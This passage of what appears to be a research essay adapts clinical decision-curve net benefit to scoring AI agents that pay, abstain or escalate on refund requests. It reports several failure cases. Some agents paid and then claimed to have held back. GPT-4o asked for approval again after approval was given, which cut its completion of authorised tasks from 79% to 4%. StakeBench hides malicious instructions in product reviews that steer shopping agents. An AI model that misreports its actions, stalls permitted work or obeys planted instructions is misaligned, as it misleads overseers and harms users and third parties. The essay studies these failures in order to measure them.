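### What each outcome is worth

Each of the four cells in the clinical table has a counterpart in the agent's decision. Paying a customer who is owed money corresponds to treating a patient who has the disease, and paying one who isn't corresponds to treating a healthy patient. The agent can also correctly refuse a customer who isn't owed money, or wrongly refuse one who is.

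This table leaves out failures in carrying out a valid request. An agent may try to make a payment that is due but give up after an error, so that the customer receives nothing. This harmless failure has the same value as not acting. The agent may also pay the wrong amount, pay the wrong person or pay twice, and such a botched execution is harmful even though the request was valid. In *AGIBenchmark*, for example, the system at first reports a refund only as "processing", and the agent has to look up whether it went through. An agent that mistook this for a failure and submitted the refund again could pay the customer twice.

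The agent can also escalate a request to a person. Let e be the cost of that person's time per request, measured, like w, in units of the benefit of one right act. If the person always decides correctly, escalating a valid request gets the customer paid at a cost of e, and escalating an invalid one costs e and gains nothing.

| Task | Outcome | Clinical equivalent | Value if "task not done" is zero | Value if "a person does it" is zero |
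|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should-act | Right act | True positive | 1 | e |
| Should-act | Needless abstention | False negative | 0 | −(1 − e) |
| Should-act | Harmless failure | None | 0 | −(1 − e) |
| Should-act | Botched execution | None | −w | −(1 + w − e) |
| Should-act | Escalation | None | 1 − e | 0 |
| Should-abstain | Wrong act | False positive | −w | −(w − e) |
| Should-abstain | Correct abstention | True negative | 0 | e |
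| Should-abstain | Escalation | None | −e | 0 |

Suppose that among N cases the agent makes R right acts and W wrong ones, including botched executions. It escalates E cases, and E₁ of these are should-act tasks. With "task not done" as zero, its net benefit is

NB = (R + E₁ − wW − eE)/N.

Without escalation, this is the clinical formula with right and wrong acts in place of true and false positives. The term eE resembles the deduction for a harmful or costly test, which Fan and colleagues also describe, but it applies only to the cases the agent escalates. If botched payments do much more or less harm than payments to ineligible customers, they need a separate weight.

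Some cases need a rule before grading starts. *AgentAbstain* gives no credit to an agent that stops without saying why, which happened in 17.8% of runs on should-abstain tasks. For net benefit, these runs count as correct abstentions because no money moved, although the evaluator could deduct something for leaving a customer waiting. In another 2.6% of runs, the agent took the action and then claimed to have held back. If money moved, that counts as a wrong act, whatever the agent said afterwards.

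Three of the models tried to transfer $5 million when they should have abstained, and the transfers failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money. With a real account, the transfers might have gone through, so it is safer to count each attempt as a wrong act.

Lucky guesses count as right acts, so an agent that pays without checking eligibility gets full credit whenever the customer happens to be eligible. This distorts the score less than it would distort a success rate, because the same habit leads the agent to pay ineligible customers, and each of those payments carries a penalty of w. But the test needs enough should-abstain tasks for the habit to show.

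Published scores don't always provide the counts for this table. On should-act tasks, *AgentAbstain* checks whether the agent took the required actions but not how well it carried out the whole task, so an agent that botches the task can still be counted as a success.

### Escalation and the choice of zero

Agents sometimes escalate cases they could have settled. In an example from *XYEval* (2026), a customer demands compensation for a flight that has already taken place. The agent tells the customer that the policy forbids a refund, but transfers the conversation to a person when the customer insists on a supervisor. A refusal would have been worth zero, and the transfer is worth −e. If the agent would otherwise have given in and paid, it would have lost w, so the transfer is a small loss by comparison.

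Asking the customer a question is different from escalating. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian distinguish between asking for clarification, making a single limited check and handing the case to a person. A check is only another reading step. When the agent asks for clarification, the evaluator can supply the answer and grade what the agent does next, perhaps with a small deduction for the customer's time. If the test ends at the question, the benchmark records an abstention that a short reply might have prevented.

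However, some agents ask for approval again after the user has given it. When Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian instructed GPT-4o to pause before risky actions, the share of authorised tasks it completed fell from 79% to 4%. They attribute such collapses to these repeated requests. A customer in that position never gets the payment, so the outcome should be labelled needless abstention.

The table's last column sets zero at a different baseline, in which the airline's staff handle every request. If they do so today, the customer would still get an answer without the agent, and the agent mainly saves staff time. A right act is worth only e, because a person would have made the payment anyway. A wrong act loses w − e. A botched execution loses 1 more than a wrong act, because a person would have paid that customer correctly.

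Changing which policy scores zero subtracts the same total from every policy tested on the same tasks, so it can't change their order. It does change the probability at which the agent should act, because the alternative to acting is now escalating to a person. If the agent's only possible mistake is to pay someone who isn't eligible, the harm-to-benefit ratio becomes (w − e)/e and the threshold becomes 1 − e/w. With w = 5 and e = 0.3, acting is better than doing nothing if the payment is at least 83% likely to be right, but better than escalating only if it is at least 94% likely.

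*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same threshold from costs alone. In its model, a correct act costs nothing, a wrong act costs c_w, and an escalation costs c_ℓ for the person's labour. The agent should act when its probability of being correct is above 1 − c_ℓ/c_w. If a mistake costs four times as much as an escalation, this threshold is 75%.

Both versions assume that the person decides correctly. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, drop this assumption for a person who either accepts an AI's recommendation or does the work. A correct decision earns 1, a wrong one loses β, and doing the work costs λ. If the person would be correct with probability a, accepting is better when the recommendation's probability of being correct is at least

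a − λ/(1 + β).

With β = 1 and λ = 0.5, this is 75% if the person never errs and 65% if they are correct 90% of the time. The agent should therefore decide more cases by itself when staff are less reliable.

Bansal and colleagues also assume that the person is equally accurate on every case, but they may be less accurate on the difficult cases that an agent is likely to escalate. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) uses a similar model to show that, when checking takes effort, people have reason to accept an AI's answer even if their own would be more accurate. If the agent attaches a recommendation to each escalated case, the staff may approve it without checking it, and the value of 1 − e is then too high.

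### Why "treat everyone" does not carry over

A doctor could biopsy every man, so the clinical line for treating everyone describes a real policy. The equivalent for an agent would be to carry out every request, with a net benefit of (1 − q) − qw, where q is the base rate of should-abstain tasks. But only an agent that never botches a task could follow this policy. A real agent that always proceeds fails on some valid requests, sometimes harmfully, so its net benefit is usually lower.

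The closest real policy is the same agent with an instruction never to abstain. It has to be a separate run, because the evaluator can't tell from the original run how the agent would have handled the requests it refused or escalated. If it completes a share s of the should-act tasks, botches a share b and carries out every request it should have refused, its net benefit is

NB = (1 − q)(s − bw) − qw.

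The difference between this run and the original one is the value of the agent's freedom to abstain and escalate.

### Choosing the reference policies

Never acting has a net benefit of zero when "task not done" is assigned a value of zero. Ordinary scoring can give this policy a higher score. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that did nothing scored 38% on τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% on its retail tasks. In some airline tasks the agent should refuse a refund, so the database ends up correct even if the agent does nothing.

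Always escalating has a net benefit of 1 − q − e if the person makes no mistakes. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju point out that an agent that does this saves nobody any work. The policy is still a demanding reference, because its net benefit is what the airline could achieve with careful staff.

Real staff make mistakes, so current practice needs its own line. If staff approve a share s of the payments that are due and a share f of those that aren't, their net benefit is (1 − q)s − qfw − e. Measuring s and f requires giving staff the same cases as the agent or auditing the staff's past decisions.

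The following figures are invented. Out of 100 requests, 70 are valid and 30 aren't.

| Result | Agent allowed to abstain | Same agent told never to abstain | Current staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right acts | 54 | 62 | 67 |
| Botched executions | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Harmless failures | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Needless abstentions | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Valid requests escalated | 7 | 0 | – |
| Wrong acts on invalid requests | 3 | 30 | 2 |
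| Correct abstentions | 21 | 0 | 28 |
| Invalid requests escalated | 6 | 0 | – |

With e = 0.3, the net benefits are as follows.

| Policy | w = 1 | w = 5 | w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent allowed to abstain | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Same agent told never to abstain | 0.28 | −1.08 | −2.78 |
| Always escalate, no mistakes | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Current staff | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Never act | 0 | 0 | 0 |

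The agent is better than never acting if w is below about 11.4, better than the current staff if w is below 6.7, and better than faultless staff only if w is below 3.4. If an evaluation compared the agent only with never acting, the agent would look useful to an airline with a w of 10, even though the airline's current staff do better.

The agent's own figures still assume that its 13 escalated cases go to someone who makes no mistakes. If the current staff handle them with their usual error rates, the agent is better than the staff alone only when w is below about 5.8. The limit is lower if those cases are harder than average.

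### Opt-in and opt-out curves

The best way to draw the curve depends on what happens now. *The package rmda*, a guide to software for decision curves, distinguishes two clinical situations. If doctors normally treat no one, a model can pick out high-risk patients who should "opt in" to treatment. If they normally treat everyone, it can pick out low-risk patients who should "opt out". The opt-in net benefit is the usual clinical formula, and the opt-out net benefit is

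TN/N − (1/w) × FN/N,

where TN are the healthy patients who rightly avoid treatment and FN are the diseased patients who miss it. The guide also standardises each formula so that a perfect model scores 1.

Both forms rank models in the same order at any threshold, but the gap between models differs in size on the two plots because opt-out net benefit is in units of harm avoided. In the heart disease data that Rousson and Zumbrunn used, the better model's advantage was visible from a threshold of about 0.2 on the opt-in plot and about 0.1 on the opt-out plot. For an agent whose mistakes are very harmful, the opt-out plot instead makes the gap smaller. At w = 10, the gap is a tenth of its size on the opt-in plot.

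The opt-in form suits an agent that isn't yet in use, since without it no agent makes payments. If staff currently handle the requests, their line should be on the same plot. The opt-out form suits an agent that already acts freely, when the question is whether to add a guardrail or let it abstain. The clinical opt-out formula needs one change, because its zero is treating everyone. For an agent, the zero should be the measured performance of the free-acting version:

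opt-out NB = (wrong acts prevented − (right acts lost + eE)/w)/N.

A valid request that the agent passes to a person doesn't count as lost, because the customer still gets the payment.

In the airline example, allowing the agent to abstain and escalate prevents 29 of 34 wrong acts. It loses one right act overall and uses staff time worth 3.9. At w = 10, the opt-out net benefit is 0.29, equivalent to preventing 29 wrong payments per 100 requests without losing any right payments or using staff time. An airline that already lets the agent pay everyone should clearly allow it to abstain and escalate. But the improved agent's opt-in net benefit is only 0.07, and the airline would do better to give the work back to its staff.

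## Setting the harm-to-benefit ratio

The airline agent in the last example does better than faultless staff if w is below 3.4 and worse than never acting if w is above 11.4. An airline can use those results only if it has a rough idea of its own w. Doctors face the same difficulty with biopsies, and researchers address it by asking doctors about their practice.

### Asking for a number

To set the threshold for biopsies, a doctor decides how many they would do to find one cancer. If the answer is N, the threshold is 1/N and w is 1/(N − 1). Vickers and colleagues look for a range of reasonable answers rather than a single correct one. They set its limits by considering patients who clearly should or shouldn't have a biopsy. Their urologist puts the lower limit at 5% partly because about 5% of 70-year-old men have high-grade cancer, and doctors don't biopsy nearly every man that age.

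One criticism is that the harm-to-benefit ratio is subjective. Vickers and colleagues reply that analysts can easily vary it and see whether the conclusion changes. They add that a doctor with no idea what risk would justify a biopsy has no use for a predicted risk.

For an agent that pays refunds, the matching question is how many correct refunds would make up for one wrong one. An answer of nine gives a w of 9 and a threshold of 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. The wording matters a little, since "one wrong refund in ten" gives a w of 9 and "ten correct refunds for each wrong one" gives a w of 10.

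The question has to be about a batch of equally doubtful refunds. Otherwise, a manager who accepts one error in 100 may be thinking of the agent's overall error rate. Suppose an agent pays 1,000 refunds, of which 980 are certain to be right and 20 are only 50% likely to be right. It will make about ten errors, so it meets an overall target of 1%. But with a threshold of 99%, it should have withheld all 20 of the doubtful refunds.

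### From costs to thresholds

Setting w is awkward for refunds because a correct refund brings the airline no money. If the airline counted only its own cash, every payment would be a loss and w would have no meaning. So the airline also has to assign a value to giving customers the refunds its policy promises. Comparing the agent with the staff who would otherwise handle the request avoids this problem, because a customer who is owed money gets it either way.

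Let R be the cost of a wrong act divided by the cost of an escalation. In these terms, the threshold that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive for acting instead of escalating, and the w that matches it, are

t = 1 − 1/R and w = R − 1.

If R is 4, for example, the threshold is 75% and w is 3.

In *Answer or Abstain*, Jiang (2026) makes the same conversion for language models that answer questions. The penalty is 1 for abstaining and 1/(1 − t) for an error, which is 4 at a threshold t of 75% and 10 at 90%. Jiang relates this to the "reject option" that Chow analysed in 1970, in which the penalty is 1 for an error and 1 − t for declining to decide.

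Suppose that it costs the airline $4 in staff time to review a request, and that wrongly issuing a $100 certificate costs it the full $100. R is then 25, w is 24 and the threshold is 96%. For a family of four the certificates come to $400 and the threshold is 99%, so even a single kind of payment can need several thresholds. (Some customers never use their certificates, which would lower the cost and the threshold.)

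A manager who doesn't know these costs can set R by asking how many requests they would have a person check to stop one wrong payment. This is the closest counterpart to the biopsy question, because a check, like a biopsy, is a precaution that is usually unnecessary.

### Thresholds close to 100%

The urologist's thresholds range from 5% to 20%, so w is between about 0.05 and 0.25. An agent whose errors cause serious harm may need a threshold of 90%, 99% or 99.9%, which makes w 9, 99 or 999.

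Part of this contrast arises because the urologist's threshold is a probability of cancer, while the airline's is a probability that the action is correct. A small chance of cancer is enough to justify a biopsy because the biopsy is the cautious choice, but with a commit action the cautious choice is usually to hold back, so going ahead requires a high chance of being correct. If the airline instead stated the chance of error at which a person should step in, its threshold of 96% would become 4%, close to the urologist's lower limit.

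However, net benefit depends on w, which grows very fast as t approaches 100%. Raising t from 10% to 10.5% increases w by about 6%, while raising t from 99% to 99.5% doubles w. The table applies several thresholds to the airline agent that can abstain and escalate, assuming its decisions stay the same at every threshold.

| Threshold t | w | Net benefit | Net benefit × (1 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|
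| 50% | 1 | 0.52 | 0.261 |
| 75% | 3 | 0.42 | 0.105 |
| 90% | 9 | 0.12 | 0.012 |
| 95% | 19 | −0.38 | −0.019 |
| 99% | 99 | −4.38 | −0.044 |
| 99.9% | 999 | −49.38 | −0.049 |

On a linear axis from 0 to 100%, the last four rows would share a tenth of the width. A logarithmic axis for w, with the matching values of t marked beside it, works better because it spaces 9, 99 and 999 almost evenly. For the same reason, asking people for a cost or a count works better than asking for a percentage. Few managers have a firm view on whether they want 99% or 99.5%, but choosing between 99 and 199 correct refunds for each wrong one is easier.

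The vertical axis is also a problem, because a few errors at a high threshold push net benefit far below zero. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) avoids this with a rule that, at threshold t, scores a correct answer 1 − t, a wrong answer −t and an abstention 0. At a threshold of 85%, a correct answer scores 0.15 and a wrong one −0.85. The result is net benefit multiplied by 1 − t, as in the last column of the table. The ranking of policies at each threshold stays the same, and no score can go below −1. As t approaches 100%, the airline agent's score approaches −0.05, because it acts wrongly in 5% of cases. However, the score is no longer measured in right acts.

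### Stating the ratio in the question

The most prominent proposal to score language models this way is in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). They argue that models keep making confident false statements partly because most benchmarks use plain accuracy, which rewards guessing. They propose adding a confidence target, t, to each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, so the model should answer only if it is more than t confident.

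That penalty is w, so a model's average score is its net benefit. The 2025 paper suggests targets of 50%, 75% and 90%, and lists their penalties as 1, 2 and 9. For the 75% target, the formula gives 3, not 2. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above 67%. The later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), has the correct penalty of 3.

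Penalties for wrong answers are common in exams, and some benchmarks already had them. What Kalai and colleagues add is that the model should know the penalty in advance, as exam candidates do. If the penalty is secret, a cautious model wins under a harsh one and a bold model wins under a mild one, so no model that makes mistakes is best in general. If the question states the penalty, one model can adapt to all of them and could be the best at every threshold. (Whether models actually obey a stated target is a separate question, which *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tests on open models.)

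Under this penalty, the target t is the lowest confidence at which the model should answer. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes it as the accuracy that the user requires, but a calibrated model that follows the rule will usually be right more often than t. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) gives its models only the penalty, so they must work out the threshold, w/(1 + w), themselves.

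In the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues tried the idea on four frontier models of 2025, using 4,326 short factual questions. They also tested a simple way to reduce false answers, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. When the questions didn't mention a penalty, this lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so the model would do worse on a leaderboard based on accuracy. But the published scores imply that it also cut wrong answers from 28% to 9%. Per 100 questions, the model gives up ten correct answers to avoid 19 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if w is above about 0.5, equivalent to a threshold of roughly a third.

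Without this safeguard, all four models scored below zero at stated penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better to abstain every time. Frontier models could therefore fail to beat the reference policy of never acting, even on simple questions.

Kalai and colleagues concede that these penalties don't measure real harm. Ideal penalties would, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. They accept targets that are "somewhat arbitrary or even random" because they want to see whether a model can adjust. Such targets are enough for that test, but not for deciding whether to let a model pay refunds. A decision curve partly addresses this problem by covering a range of w.

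### Benchmarks with one built-in rate

Many benchmarks that penalise errors still use a single rate. In 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, which introduced the SimpleQA questions, suggested subtracting a penalty for each wrong answer and acknowledged that its size would be somewhat arbitrary. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, adopted the suggestion for a test of 6,000 factual questions and set the penalty at 1. With c correct and i incorrect answers among N questions, their index is

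100 × (c − i)/N,

which is 100 times the net benefit at w = 1. The implied threshold is 50%. A model that never answered would have scored 0, enough for fourth place among the 36 models tested at the time. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a results page from the benchmarking firm behind the test, now calls the index a "Net Score", and zero still means as many correct answers as incorrect ones. Kalai and colleagues say of a score with this penalty that a 50% threshold is better than the usual 0% but doesn't suit every use.

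The exchange rate in the firm's broader Intelligence Index is less obvious. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this test counts for 10% of the index, and another 5% depends on the hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't answer correctly. If a model answers 50% of the questions correctly and 10% wrongly, turning an abstention into a wrong answer lowers the index by about 1.25 times as much as turning it into a correct answer raises it. If the model answers 50% correctly and 30% wrongly, the ratio is about 2.5. The exchange rate therefore depends on how the model did on the other questions, even though a mistake is equally bad for the user in both cases.

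### Whose ratio counts

A man who has a biopsy bears the harm himself if it is unnecessary and gets the benefit if it finds a cancer. Vickers and colleagues think researchers don't need to consult patients directly about the range of thresholds in a study, because a sensible range already allows for patients' different preferences. This argument is less reassuring for AI agents, whose mistakes can harm people the operator has no reason to consider.

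Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, study this problem in online shopping. Their benchmark, StakeBench, hides malicious instructions in product reviews and similar content, and classifies the harm by whether it falls on the user, a seller or the shopping platform. In 3,168 attacked runs across four agent-model combinations, attacks on sellers succeeded most often. Attacks on users succeeded about half the time, mostly without disrupting the purchase the user had asked for.

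One example from Wang and colleagues is a planted review that steers an agent towards a particular product. The user may be satisfied with the product, while competing sellers lose a sale and the platform's rankings become less trustworthy. Wang and colleagues argue that a single attack success rate helps none of these parties, because each makes its own decisions about agents and defences.

If an evaluator asked the user how many good purchases would make up for one like this, the answer might be none, since the user has lost nothing. A competing seller might answer that no number would be enough, because the seller gains nothing from the user's good purchases. Each answer leaves out what happens to somebody else. The evaluator therefore needs to estimate the harm to each party in a common unit, such as money, and add it up:

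w = (harm to user + harm to sellers + harm to platform)/benefit of a right act.

Suppose that these harms are 0, 6 and 2 times the benefit. Then w is 8 and the threshold is 89%, although a user who considered only their own harm would let the agent buy at any probability. Someone also has to decide whether to count the seller's gain from a sale won with a planted review.

A separate curve for the user also helps. If an agent's net benefit is positive with the user's w but negative with the total w, the agent is useful to its user only because other people bear the harm.

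### Errors of different severity

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme treats all errors as equally bad, and they point out that a made-up acronym does less harm than a false statement about how many people an elevator can carry. The same problem arises when one agent makes several kinds of mistake. Consider two agents that each handle 1,000 refund requests, with invented results:

| Result | Agent A | Agent B |
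|---|---|---|
| Right refunds | 940 | 940 |
| Minor errors (a few dollars too much) | 10 | 50 |
| Severe errors (money sent to a stranger) | 4 | 1 |
| Abstentions | 46 | 9 |

If every error has the same weight, agent A has 14 wrong acts and agent B has 51, so A is better at every positive w. If minor and severe errors have separate weights, w₁ and w₂, the net benefit is

NB = (right acts − w₁ × minor errors − w₂ × severe errors)/N.

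Agent B makes three fewer severe errors but 40 more minor ones. It is the better agent if a severe error is more than about 13 times as bad as a minor one, which seems likely when the money has gone to a stranger.

A curve has only one horizontal axis, so the evaluator can fix the ratio between the classes and vary the overall scale. Rabanser and colleagues weight high severity four times as heavily as low. The evaluator can also set the ratio by asking, for example, how many small overpayments would be as bad as one refund to a stranger. The answer depends partly on whether someone can undo the error. The evaluator should then redraw the curve with a few other ratios to see whether the ranking holds.

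Severity also affects when an agent should act. Suppose a minor error has a weight of 1 and a severe one has a weight of 100. If 1% of errors are severe, the average weight is 1.99 and the threshold is about 67%. If 5% are severe, the average is 5.95 and the threshold is about 86%. A single threshold is correct for every request only if all requests have the same mix of errors. Kerr and colleagues have to make a similar assumption, that expected harm is equal for all healthy patients. When the agent can tell in advance that more is at stake, as with a $5,000 refund, it is simpler to give those requests their own threshold and curve. Separate weights are more useful when severity becomes clear only afterwards.

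### Harms without an exchange rate

Some people would refuse to answer these questions. If an agent reveals a woman's new address to her violent former husband, they might say that no number of completed refunds makes up for it, and that even comparing the two is wrong.

One reply is that anyone who decides whether to deploy the agent sets a rate anyway. Suppose the agent makes one such disclosure for every 200,000 requests it completes correctly, and nobody would handle those requests without it. A company that knows this and deploys the agent is acting as if a disclosure were at most 200,000 times as bad as a completed request is good, and a company that refuses is acting as if it were at least that bad. Either decision narrows the range of possible rates but doesn't reveal an exact one.

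This is a good answer to the claim that no rate exists, but a weaker one to the claim that the trade is wrong. The woman never agreed to the risk and the refunds go to other people, so a company can treat her unjustly even if it applies its implied rate consistently.

A complete ban on the harm corresponds to a threshold of 100%. Jiang includes this case, in which any chance of error makes the loss infinite. Taken literally, the ban would prevent every real agent from acting, and human staff too if they ever make the same mistake. A more practical rule is to set a cap, such as one disclosure per million requests, and use net benefit to choose among the agents that meet it. But a cap also implies a harm-to-benefit ratio. If lowering the cap from two disclosures per million to one means turning away another 50,000 valid requests, whoever lowers it treats one disclosure as at least as bad as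 50,000 lost requests.

An evaluator can leave such a harm out of w and report its frequency beside the curve, as long as the curve is clearly labeled as excluding it. Otherwise, readers who would count the harm will think the agent is better than it is.

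## Obtaining the agent's decisions at each threshold

A clinical model gives each patient a probability, which an evaluator can later compare with any threshold. But an agent may leave only a record of what it did. To draw the agent's decision curve, the evaluator has to find out what the agent would do at other thresholds, or assume that it would do the same thing. There are three procedures for this.

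| Procedure | Runs of the test | What the curve measures |
|---|---|---|
| Score the agent's fixed behaviour | One for all ratios | The agent as it normally behaves |
| Collect a probability before each commit action and apply the threshold outside the agent | One for all ratios | The agent combined with an external rule |
| State the stakes in the prompt | One for each ratio | How well the agent adapts to the stakes by itself |

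### Fixed behaviour

If the agent's decisions stay the same, only the weight on its wrong acts changes. For the airline agent that can abstain and escalate, the earlier figures give

NB = 0.571 − 0.05w.

If the agent's decisions don't change with the threshold, its net benefit is a straight line in w, the harm of a wrong act relative to the benefit of a right one. The line starts at the net benefit the agent would have if wrong acts did no harm, and for each unit increase in w it falls by the share of cases in which the agent acts wrongly. One run of the agent is therefore enough for every threshold, and existing logs may be sufficient. The blood marker for prostate cancer also gives the same result at every threshold.

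An agent has some default level of caution even if nobody chose it. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, four models classified people's risk of diabetes as high or low. When the prompt didn't mention costs, the models rated 88% to 98% of the people with diabetes as high risk, but also 51% to 72% of those without it. That default might suit decisions about who gets a cheap follow-up test, but not who gets a risky treatment.

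Scoring fixed behaviour gives no credit to an agent that would be more careful if asked. An evaluator can partly correct this by testing the agent under several instructions and plotting net benefit against w for each. The version of the airline agent that never abstains has a net benefit of 0.62 − 0.34w, so it is better than the cautious version only if w is below about 0.17. The highest line at each w shows the net benefit an operator could achieve by choosing the instruction that suits their stakes.

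### A threshold outside the agent

When each task contains one decision, the second procedure has four steps:

1. Tell the agent to propose an action on every task, however doubtful.
2. Stop it just before the commit action, and record the action and the agent's probability that it is right.
3. Grade the proposed actions.
4. At each threshold t, count a proposal as an act if its probability is at least t, and otherwise as an abstention or an escalation.

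The first step matters because a request the agent refuses has no probability to compare with t. The result describes the agent together with the rule, so it would mislead an operator who installed the agent alone. Some systems include such a rule. In *ReDAct* (2026), a small model proposes each action, and a larger model takes over if the proposal's uncertainty score is too high.

The evaluator also has to choose what the probability refers to. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), the agent gives a number from 0 to 100 with every action for how likely the whole task is to succeed. The paper's reason is that several actions may be correct at one step. For a refund, the evaluator has already listed the right answers, so the agent can give the probability that the payment itself is correct. The two probabilities can differ, since an agent might be sure that a customer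 is owed money but doubt that it can finish the rest of the request.

*Last Step Matters* (2026) compares three places to ask for the agent's probability estimate: in the last field of the tool call, in a tag just before the call, and in a separate call to the model. Only the separate call leaves the agent's normal run undisturbed. In the paper, the agent estimates how likely an action is to retrieve relevant information, which would be the wrong thing to estimate for a payment.

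Agents' probabilities are often poorly calibrated. According to *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), tools that gather evidence, such as web search, make agents systematically overconfident. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that an agent has one confidence about whether to call a tool and another in its final answer, and one can be too high while the other is too low, so each needs its own calibration and threshold.

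Coarse answers can also make different thresholds produce the same decisions. This happened in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), where many stated confidence scores were tied. One model in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* gave its confidence only in steps of 0.1, although its prompt allowed more decimals. With such a model, every threshold above 90% selects only the actions with a stated probability of 100%. The ratios that matter for harmful errors, from 9 to 999, correspond to thresholds from 90% to 99.9%. Asking how many errors to expect in 1,000 similar payments would allow finer answers, but not necessarily more accurate ones.

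The probability doesn't have to come from the agent. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a separate statistical model to predict when a language model's content moderation decisions are correct. This predictor uses the language model's output probabilities, its stated confidence and its reports of missing evidence or unclear policy. A human review cost about 0.64 times as much as a missed error, which implies that a human should review any decision with less than a 36% probability of being correct. However, the printed cost formula credits each caught error twice, and minimising it with calibrated probabilities would raise this threshold to 68%. Bachar and colleagues tuned their cut-off on separate data and arrived at about 50%. An external rule therefore also depends on correct costs.

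### Stakes in the prompt

In the third procedure, the evaluator tells the agent how bad a wrong act is, lets it decide, and repeats the test at each ratio. With 100 tasks and six ratios, this takes 600 runs, or more if the agent behaves differently between runs. The curve measures what an operator would get by writing the stakes into the agent's instructions.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* describes two checks that don't require probabilities. As the threshold rises, the agent should not act more often, and it should not act on a case that it declined at a lower threshold. Random variation between runs can cause a few reversals of this second kind. The paper also shows why the evaluator should try several wordings. At a stated threshold of 75%, models abstained on an average of 20% of questions with the original wording, 35% with one paraphrase, and 10% with another.

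### Escalation when the accuracy is known

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju studied how eight models, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families, choose between acting and escalating. The models predicted whether guests would cancel hotel bookings, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether people would consider a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. Records of real decisions provided the correct answers.

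Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read a case and a hint about how predictable the case was, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 had their loans approved. It then made a prediction. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate. The researchers plotted how often each model escalated at each level of accuracy and fitted a straight line to the points. They defined the model's implicit threshold as the accuracy at which the line crosses 50% escalation.

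Every model escalated less as accuracy rose, but the implicit thresholds ranged from about 53% for GPT-5-mini to more than 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold above 100% means that the line predicts escalation more than half the time even when the prediction is certain to be right. (The paper's introduction associates low thresholds with escalating, but its results show the reverse.)

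Under the formula t = 1 − 1/R, these thresholds imply that GPT-5-mini treats an error as about twice as bad as an escalation. The smaller GPT-5-nano, with a threshold of 91%, treats it as about 11 times as bad. An airline that switched from one to the other would change its tolerance for wrong payments, perhaps without noticing. Model size doesn't predict which model is more cautious. In the Qwen3.5 family, the larger model is, with a threshold of 81% against 56% for the smaller one.

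The researchers then removed the hint. If a model escalated as often without it as it had with an 85% hint, they inferred that the model estimated its own accuracy at 85%. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini's average estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates for individual conditions were as much as 38 points too low on loans and 27 points too high on Wikipedia comments.

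In another test, the prompt said that implementing a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, so the correct threshold was 75%. The table shows how often the models made the right choice between acting and escalating.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy hint only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With the cost stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

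Stating the cost hardly helped Qwen3.5-9B unless it could also reason at length. GPT-5-mini always does some reasoning, which may be why the stated cost helped it even at its lowest reasoning setting.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that took the accuracy from the hint, multiplied the error rate by R and compared the result with 1. Afterwards the model chose correctly in 98% to 100% of cases on every dataset, including the films, which were not in its training data. Without the hint, this fell to about 84%. The model's arithmetic was still correct, but it had not learned to judge how likely it was to be right, so it made up an accuracy, typically between 75% and 85%. At R = 4, where the threshold is 75%, it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

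The models made yes-or-no predictions with fixed costs and had no tools. The thresholds might differ for an agent that makes real payments.

### Whether decisions follow stated stakes

Other researchers have changed the stated stakes without telling the models how accurate they are. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions. They told each model to ask for help if its confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o asked for help more often as the threshold rose, but it was too cautious. When its confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, yet it was already as likely to ask for help as to answer at a threshold of about 46%.

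The models also weighted their own confidence differently from one another. In a model that follows the rule, one extra point of confidence offsets a one-point rise in the threshold. It offset 1.80 points for GPT-4o, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma 3. The first prompt had little effect on Gemma, so Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that made it abstain most reliably.

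*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* found that models adjusted their decisions much less. They answered almost every question whether the penalty for an error was 0.1 or 100, even on a very hard exam. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

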